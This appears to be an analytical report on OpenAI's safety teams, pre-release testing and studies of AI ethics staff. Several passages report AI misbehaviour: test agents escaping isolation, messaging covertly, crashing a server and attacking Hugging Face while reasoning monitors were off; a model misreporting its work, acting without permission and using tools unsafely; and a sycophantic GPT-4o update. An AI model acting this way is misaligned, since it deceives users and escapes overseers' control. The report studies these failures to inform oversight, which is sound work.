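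The new arrangement is also less distributed than it may sound. A biologist who reports to the head of safety has more protection from launch pressure than one who reports to a product manager, though how much more depends partly on the head of safety's position. OpenAI had merged safety and research under one vice-president that same month, so safety staff may now answer, one or two levels up, to an executive also responsible for making models more capable.

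Constantin points out that the reorganisation came only weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reorganisation can't have caused the attack, which happened first. Having a Preparedness team was also not enough to prevent the attack, but that team's job was to assess catastrophic risks, and other teams may have been responsible for securing the test environment.

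### The case for distributed staffing

Safety specialists who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. If a model starts cheating on its coding exercises in the second week of training, a safety researcher in the training group might notice within days and help fix the exercises. A separate team that receives the finished model two months later may find the same habit, but by then the company has to choose between retraining the model, which is expensive, and adding a filter, which may not work as well.

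Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case when Leike resigned. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the development of new models, with more testing of models in progress and less theory about future ones. Kahn read this as a change in the company's whole approach to safety.

Another argument for distributed staffing is that the Superalignment team, as a separate group, had to ask for compute and could be refused. A safety researcher inside the group that trains the next flagship model can sometimes run an experiment on compute the group already has. The researcher also hears about changes of plan that might never reach a separate team.

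Distributed staffing can also protect safety work from office politics. Superalignment relied heavily on Sutskever's influence, and once he lost it, nobody else could argue for the whole team's budget. If safety researchers work in ten groups, one executive's loss of influence is less likely to affect them all.

### The case for a dedicated team

Dividing the work by subject makes it harder to see the whole risk. Suppose three specialists each accept a 5% chance that their tests have missed a serious problem. If the chances are independent, the release has about a 14% chance of containing at least one missed problem (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). Somebody has to decide whether that combined risk is tolerable.

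Some dangers also span more than one subject. The agents in the summer's attacks combined hacking skill with unauthorised communication and concealment. A cybersecurity lead would know about hacking, but alignment researchers usually handle the other two. A model might also score just below the danger level for both hacking and self-improvement, and neither lead would have a reason to raise an alarm about the combination.

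OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still reviews all subjects before a release, but the reports it reads won't cover how two abilities work together if no one has tested that. A central team can plan such tests months ahead.

Dedicated teams are also less bound by product deadlines and can compare results across projects without depending on any one of them. Their independence is limited, since executives could still refuse the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

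A stable team also retains knowledge better, because several people have worked on the same tests. If the only biosecurity specialist in a product group leaves, nobody else in the group may be able to take over. OpenAI's dedicated teams had this advantage only briefly. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders left.

Outsiders can also see when a dedicated team closes. Reporters could ask in May 2024 what had happened to Superalignment because it had a name, two public leaders and a stated purpose. If OpenAI had spread the same 25 people across the company in 2023, it could have moved them one by one to product work without anyone outside noticing.

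The history of these teams can't show which structure is safer. Each closure coincided with other changes, such as a leader's resignation, a power struggle or a coming share sale, and no outsider has comparable measures of how well the work went before and after. The arguments for each structure also apply to different tasks. Training a model to behave well benefits most from being close to development, but the case for a dedicated team is stronger when judging whether the model is safe to release, because that work benefits most from distance.

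Neither structure protects staff whom management wants to remove. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a letter to the company's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

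Whoever is right, OpenAI lost people whose knowledge would be hard to replace quickly. Wang had co-led its programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Korbak had helped find out why bad behaviour had become harder to spot in the written reasoning of the company's newest models. He had also been the technical contact for METR, an external evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on that investigation and on tests for misaligned behaviour.

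If the three did mishandle information, the company may have had little choice. In their letter, they argue that the company had previously treated similar conduct as normal and that staff no longer know what is allowed. Such uncertainty can weaken a safety team of any size, because people who are unsure of the rules will probably consult fewer outside experts and raise fewer doubts.

### David Robinson's resignation

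David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company releases a product, learns what goes wrong and fixes it. This works while mistakes are small, but he thought the stakes were rising as the models became more capable. He cited the company's failure to keep its AI from going rogue during testing.

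Robinson did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The News International summarised his complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson described a shortage of time that management had created, and hiring more people would not remove it if launches sped up to match.

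Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants. He said releases of frontier models should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. AI companies don't know how to do this, he wrote, "but other people do". If he is right, companies could start to close this gap in expertise by hiring safety engineers from other industries.

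Redundancy helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose one review misses 10% of serious hazards. If a second review is equally good and fully independent, both will miss only 1%. But if half of the first review's misses come from a blind spot that the second shares, both will miss about 5.3%, so the second catches less than half of what the first missed. Two teams that use the same tests and report to the same manager are likely to share blind spots. A second review from outside the company, or from a team with different methods, would help more.

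Redundancy also looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong. Uber's test division removed the second person from its cars after a tablet made note-taking easier, and lost a safeguard it hadn't valued. A manager streamlining an AI company could make the same mistake with two teams that appear to check the same thing.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand how a reactor works and can list most of the ways it might fail, so they know what each backup is for. Nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might misbehave, and a backup designed for known failures may not help with a new one. The nuclear industry's planning habits are easier to apply to AI. A company can decide before training what evidence it will need to release a model, who will check that evidence and what will happen if the checks take longer than expected.

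Robinson's essay is one person's account, but Robinson had to describe the safety work behind a dozen launches and would have seen where it was lacking. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

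Outside testers and live monitoring are extra safeguards of the kind he asked for, but neither gives staff more time before a launch. OpenAI shelved its Astra launch the same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which is better evidence against his picture of an unstoppable sprint.

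## Time and expertise in OpenAI's pre-release testing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026, it cancelled the launch of a more capable model because of its own test results. In between, the company changed which results could stop a launch. There is much less evidence that it gave its testers more time or more colleagues, though some had complained of having only days to work.

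### What testing takes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the failed update, describes how it tested ChatGPT models at the time. Software asked a model large sets of questions and scored its answers on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help and how the model responded on subjects such as suicide. If a model might count as a frontier model, staff also tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. People inside and outside the company then attacked the model to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming.

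Experienced staff also spend many hours talking to each new model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

Software can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but experts have to write them. They must think of the harm, work out how it would appear in a conversation and decide which answers count as bad. Measuring what the model can do also takes expertise. A model that fails a hacking task on the first try may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a hint about where to start, so a low score may reflect the tester's lack of skill as much as the model's.

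Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a score doesn't show whether the model lacked an ability, refused to use it or misunderstood the question. Reading 2,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than four working weeks. Reviewers need to know what the scores mean before they can start to judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

### From months to days

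The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, the flagship model it launched that May, into about a week. Employees said the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that short tests had become common. According to Windows Central's summary of the story, OpenAI had recently given its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers at the company also said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons.

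Many outlets repeated these claims, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times, so together they are one piece of evidence. The people quoted were anonymous. The figures also measure calendar time, not effort. Thirty people working for five days put in as many hours as three people working for fifty days, and OpenAI had more staff in 2025 than when it tested GPT-4.

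OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it was still being thorough. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. The efficiency claim is reasonable for tests that already exist. A set of biology questions gives much the same result whether software asks them in an hour or staff ask them over a month, and a company can reuse questions it wrote for earlier models. OpenAI probably spent part of GPT-4's six months of testing developing tests it could reuse on later models.

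Automation helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. Suppose a team takes two months on average to discover such an ability, and is equally likely to discover it in any week of searching.

| Length and method of testing | Chance of finding the ability |
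|---|---|
| One week | 11% |
| One week, with software making ten times as many attempts | 68% |
| Six months | 95% |

The middle row assumes that the software's attempts are as inventive as a person's. If most of them are variations on failed attempts, the chance stays close to 11%. So OpenAI may have lost nothing on its standard tests, as it claims, and still have become more likely to miss something new, as its critics claim. Its framework would not have revealed such a change, because the expert "deep dives" are optional.

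A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the company's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept its word or who was responsible. The head of the Safety Advisory Group had been in the role for only two months. According to OpenAI's spokesperson, she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including every decision on which protections a model needed.

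### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, and finished on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

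The fault came from several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up and penalised those they had given a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting that tendency.

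OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, with these results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions such as those on suicide | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behaviour seemed helpful and in line with company rules | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
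| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Sycophancy test | Whether the model flattered users | No such test in the launch process |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers worried more about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to decide whether to launch the update when the numbers were favourable but a few experts had misgivings they could not fully explain. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

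The A/B result deserved little weight against that doubt, because people often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model and a sound one could both score well. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, and that good A/B results are equally common with and without the fault. A good result then leaves the risk at 5%. Suppose also that experts express unease about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. If they express unease about an update, the chance that it is faulty rises to 24%.

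With these invented figures, a manager who delayed every update that made experts uneasy would do so unnecessarily three times out of four. The policy would still be worthwhile if a faulty release did more than about four times as much damage as a delay. For a product with 500 million weekly users, delaying a routine update by a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers seems a small harm by comparison.

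A small trial can also miss rare harm. If the update seriously affected one user in 20,000, a trial of 20,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no affected users, while a full release would reach about 25,000 of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examines the episode and the harm that followed, was prompted by an article about people sent "spiraling" by conversations with a chatbot. Such cases would barely change average ratings.

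OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its testing. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Staff, expertise or judgement

OpenAI's testers did their work and some of them sensed the problem, so a shortage of testers doesn't explain why the company released the update. A shortage of staff may help explain why it had no test for the problem. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots and how models mirror their users, but nobody had yet turned that research into a check that ran before each launch. With more engineers, the company might have built one sooner. But it wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus,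 so it might have assigned any extra engineers to something else.

The testing also had a modest expertise gap. The hands-on testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. They were well placed to notice a change in style, but a clinical psychologist might have been quicker to see that agreeing with a distressed person can be dangerous.

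How much weight OpenAI gave to testers' judgement mattered most. Even a tester who had reported that "this model is sycophantic" could not have formally blocked the launch, because OpenAI's rules did not treat a model's personality as a reason to do so. The company mostly used its tests for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts) to track progress over time, and a worrying result on them usually could not halt a release the way one on biological weapons could.

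More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently. Running the same A/B test for another month would have produced more good ratings, but OpenAI might well have found the fault if it had spent a week reading conversations and asking the uneasy testers to write down examples.

OpenAI's promised changes fit this diagnosis. It said it would add sycophancy tests, invite volunteers to try some models early and give direct feedback, and formally approve each model's behaviour before launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It did not promise testers a minimum amount of time or say it would hire more of them.

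A year later, staff again noticed a warning sign and carried on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models, using AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Not For Private Gain reconstructed these events from the company's disclosures and press reports. In May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, the staff handling the incident linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face.

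The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests. Turning them on would have required compute and some engineering, but no new discovery. As with GPT-4o, people had seen part of the problem in time. This time they had the power to pause the work, but lacked either the knowledge to recognise the danger or a rule for when to stop.

### Launches that OpenAI held back

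OpenAI has also delayed models because of what its tests found. In early August 2026, it held back a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would first expand testing and security, and would slow its work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

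Later that month, OpenAI went further and scrapped the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it was less reliably honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

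OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The case contrasts with GPT-4o's, especially because one of the two faults was deception. In April 2025, the company did little more than track its results on deception, but 17 months later those results helped stop a flagship launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests, and staff could compare its results with those of the version already on sale. Its cancellation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a launch on judgement alone if the test results were good. The decision was also easier commercially because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable still. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

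OpenAI's board has delayed launches too. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times the committee had caused a delay by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

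His evidence is valuable because he gave it under oath and sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit but not on the board of the company it oversees. It shows that the committee has real power over releases. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or over what risk. The committee's requests for data suggest that staff sometimes brought it a model before they had the test results to answer its questions. The testers may have been short of time, or the committee may simply have asked good questions.

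Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave less reassuring testimony in the same case. She said Sam Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. This was incorrect, and when asked, Murati said she did not believe Altman had been telling the truth. She left OpenAI in 2024, so her account concerns an earlier period and does not contradict Kolter's. But it shows why reviewers need to hear about every model directly, because a committee can't delay a release that bypasses it.

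### Standards, time and staff in 2026

Of the changes to OpenAI's testing, the change in standards is the best documented. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. This check comes well before a planned launch, when a bad result is easier to act on. Staff and outsiders also tested the model for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules, and the company fixed weaknesses they found.

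OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends this approach to a model's whole life. Staff keep models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse before outsiders get access. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI was late in setting some of its standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August after Astra neared the "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Not For Private Gain points out that the old version was 16 months old by then, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The company had also meant to specify safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. Staff preparing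 Astra therefore had to devise protections while testing the model.

The group also fears that OpenAI is replacing the framework with its weaker Frontier Governance Framework, which promises less outside testing. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that it will keep using the older one where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The GPT-6.1 Astra case gives the company's position some support, since OpenAI went beyond a minimal reading of its duties when it cancelled a model for dishonesty.

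It is less clear whether testers have more time. The summer's two-week training pause gave staff some extra time, but *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as "releasing new models at breakneck speed" by late September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two further models, Sol and Luna, within a month, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due soon afterwards. The same experts therefore had several sets of results to judge at about the same time, though the frequent launches don't prove that each model got only days of testing, because teams can test several models at once and related models can share tests. A fixed waiting period, which some people have proposed, would protect the experts' time more directly than a higher standard does.

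The evidence on staffing is weakest. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "shifted resources towards safety" after the summer's incident, which could mean people, compute or both. OpenAI had also just divided its preparedness work among existing teams. If its testing improved between those changes and the September cancellation, new hires are unlikely to be the main reason, because few people could have joined and learned the work in two months.

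Kolter's committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company, although the non-profit has hired people to give out grants. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to provide the non-profit with the personnel and resources it needs, free of charge. The group has asked OpenAI to disclose the committee's actual funding, staffing and access to the company's technology.

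## What studies of safety and ethics staff have found

Researchers have interviewed technology workers about AI ethics and safety since at least 2019. Most interviewees work on "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. Few work on controlling the most capable models. The interviewees describe much the same obstacles. There is much less evidence on remedies, including the training that many of the studies recommend.

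### Safety work on top of another job

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of the interviewees, who included engineers, lawyers and product managers, did some responsible AI work. Eleven did it outside their official job, and 14 worked on it alone.

Volunteers could achieve a lot. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch. But volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their promotion to do it. A company that relies on volunteers also has nobody responsible for the checks when the volunteers are busy.

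Conditions have since improved, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. Recent studies describe dedicated roles, routine fairness tests and staff whose performance targets include documenting how models behave. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had become more important.

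More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and many describe severe understaffing or burnout. These are counts of papers that mention a problem, so they don't measure what share of companies have it.

Red teams can be small and inexperienced. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main jobs. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another project's red team had four members, all part-time interns.

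### Persuading the people who launch products

Even full-time ethics staff usually can't order anyone to change a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees said most colleagues were friendly and willing in principle, but getting them to make changes took diplomacy.

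One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product. Such tactics can work, but they make safety depend on individuals' personalities. Ethics staff sometimes stopped working with teams that showed no interest, even though those teams may have needed them most.

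Launch dates made it harder for interviewees to persuade teams. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them early, while the design was still easy to change. Many teams came to them only after training the model, when any serious objection could delay the launch.

Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in red teaming. Eleven of their interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win. Another group broke into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

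The weather team had the people and skill to find a serious fault but lacked the authority to keep testing.

Results can also go unused even when nobody resists them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who evaluated products built on large language models in early 2025. People at a five-person start-up and at a large enterprise described similar trouble acting on test results.

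### Metrics that do not reward prevention

Safety staff can rarely count the harms they prevent, whereas product teams can count new users. If each launch has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, and a safety check halves that chance, a team that checks 20 launches a year will prevent one incident every five years on average. Nobody will know which launch would have caused the incident, but the delays from the checks will be visible every quarter.

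An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues worked at a company that made its money from engagement, meaning the time and attention people gave its platform. The burden of proof was on him to show that the company would lose more by leaving a feature unchanged than by slowing its users down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this, so the company carried on as before.

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also said they lacked metrics that captured the effect of their work. Some thought misleading metrics were worse than none. The review by Deng and colleagues supports this view. It describes developers who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

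A metric can narrow what testers look for. An expert in the study by Ren and colleagues received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat any of them. He could pass or fail a model on this test without learning whether it gave dangerous medical advice. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because regulators would target the least compliant.

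### Personal risk and lost knowledge

Dave eventually left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to blow the whistle with no protection. Other interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

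Red teamers face a different risk because their work can involve hours of violent or sexual material. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. At one, men who tested for AI-generated pornography complained or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), which draws on research into similar jobs, adds that short contracts, poor health benefits and possibly confidentiality agreements make it hard for testers to get help. If these conditions drive people out, the team also loses what they learned.

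Reorganisations cause similar losses even when nobody leaves. The intern on the engagement project had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics staff also lost the relationships they relied on to get things done. Staff who rely on persuasion have to start again when a product team gets a new manager, while those with formal power to stop a launch keep it. This may be one reason reorganisations such as OpenAI's can hurt safety work without job cuts.

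One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers already expect them. A team may therefore need some newcomers or outsiders as well as long-serving staff who remember past failures.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are useful for showing how a problem arises. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews with people who build or reuse red-teaming methods, argues that interviews bring out reasons and trade-offs, though observers can notice habits that people miss in themselves. Interviews can also reach people in workplaces that wouldn't admit an observer.

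Studies of safety and ethics staff are poor at showing how common a problem is. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 of the 26 interviewees (42%) did responsible AI work outside their official job. The sample was not random, since the researchers found many interviewees by asking others to recommend people, who probably moved in the same circles. Even with a random sample of 26, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

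People also choose whether to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. If 30% of ethics staff had had a warning ignored, and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to agree to an interview, they would make up 46% of the sample. The sample could equally underrepresent the people with the worst experiences, if they are the most afraid to talk or have signed the strictest agreements.

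Few studies compare safety staff with other staff. Engineers who build products also complain about deadlines, and some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that reorganisations were stressful for product teams too. To show that these problems affect safety staff more, researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions. Ali and colleagues started to do this by interviewing four machine learning workers outside ethics. One was a director in a part of the company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed the company's fairness team because launches already went through review.

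Most of the studies use the same method, so their large number doesn't solve these problems. Of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Three observed people in their normal work, and two ran controlled experiments. When dozens of interview studies agree, the problems they report are very likely real, but the studies don't measure how much harm those problems cause.

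No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover safety staff at the leading frontier developers. For those companies, the public has to rely on resignation letters, court testimony and anonymous accounts, which come disproportionately from people in conflict with their employer.

### Training that raises knowledge

Many people who do responsible AI work lack the skills for it. More than 120 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review describe a lack of expertise or training, even among staff assigned to the work. Researchers often recommend courses, but they base those recommendations on interviews, which can't show whether courses work. Companies also try to build a safety culture partly through training, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating the elements of such a culture as tools with predictable effects on risk.

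No controlled trial of training for AI safety staff appears to have been published. One obstacle is that the teams are small. If reviewers normally catch half of all faults and a course raises this to 65%, a trial that tests each person on one fault needs about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff in total. A company could run a trial with fewer people by hiding many known faults in each reviewer's normal work. For now, the closest evidence comes from studies of doctors, office workers, students and online volunteers.

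Courses can make people feel more knowledgeable. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, and 133 in a control group did not. The role-playing group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for the control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. Higher self-ratings don't necessarily mean that people are better at noticing wrong answers.

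Changes in behaviour are better evidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school students who used a chatbot for science problems. Students who took the workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than a control group. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that a course in AI literacy and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat users' mistakes. The mistakes still affected the chatbot's advice, however, and the researchers concluded that such courses may not be enough.

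### Training that improves detection

To show that training improves detection, a study has to give people both real and false alarms and count both. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They tested ordinary volunteers and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The training was a five-minute lesson on flaws in AI-made portraits, such as odd teeth or hair, followed by ten practice faces with feedback.

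| Group | People | AI-made faces correctly flagged | Real faces wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers, no training | 61 | 31% | 46% |
| Ordinary volunteers, trained | 70 | 51% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers, no training | 63 | 41% | 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 76 | 64% | 37% |

The last column is calculated from the group averages that Gray and colleagues report, and could be off by a few points. The lesson raised ordinary volunteers' detection rate by 20 points, but afterwards they flagged real faces just as often as artificial ones, so their accuracy had only risen from below chance to chance. Trained super-recognisers caught many more fakes without raising more false alarms.

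Training also made people slower. Ordinary volunteers took 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without, and super-recognisers took 4.3 seconds instead of 2.2. If the same happened in a safety team, trained reviewers would need nearly twice as long to get through the same cases.

The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested people straight after the lesson. An earlier experiment they cite found no significant improvement over a control group from any of three kinds of training. Lessons about visible flaws become less useful when a new image generator stops producing those flaws, which suggests that AI reviewers would need regular retraining.

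The largest workplace trial tested training against phishing, in which fraudsters email people to trick them into clicking a harmful link. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups, according to their Black Hat slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*. Four groups got a lesson when they clicked a fake link, each in a different format, and the fifth saw only an error page.

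In a large trial that measured how hospital employees handled fake phishing emails in their real jobs, anti-phishing lessons improved results by an average of just 1.7%, according to SC Media's *Black Hat*. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* also reported no significant link between recently completing the compulsory annual security course and resisting the emails. The result is more relevant to engineers who do safety checks alongside other work than to dedicated AI testers, who are looking for faults rather than trying to get through their email.

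### Expertise, experience and better tools

Doctors' work is closer to that of AI reviewers, because they have to judge expert-sounding advice in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

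Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. Reading the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants read it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

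Like Uber's safety operator, the doctors had learned about the danger and were still vulnerable to it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial didn't include any, so it can't show whether the course helped.

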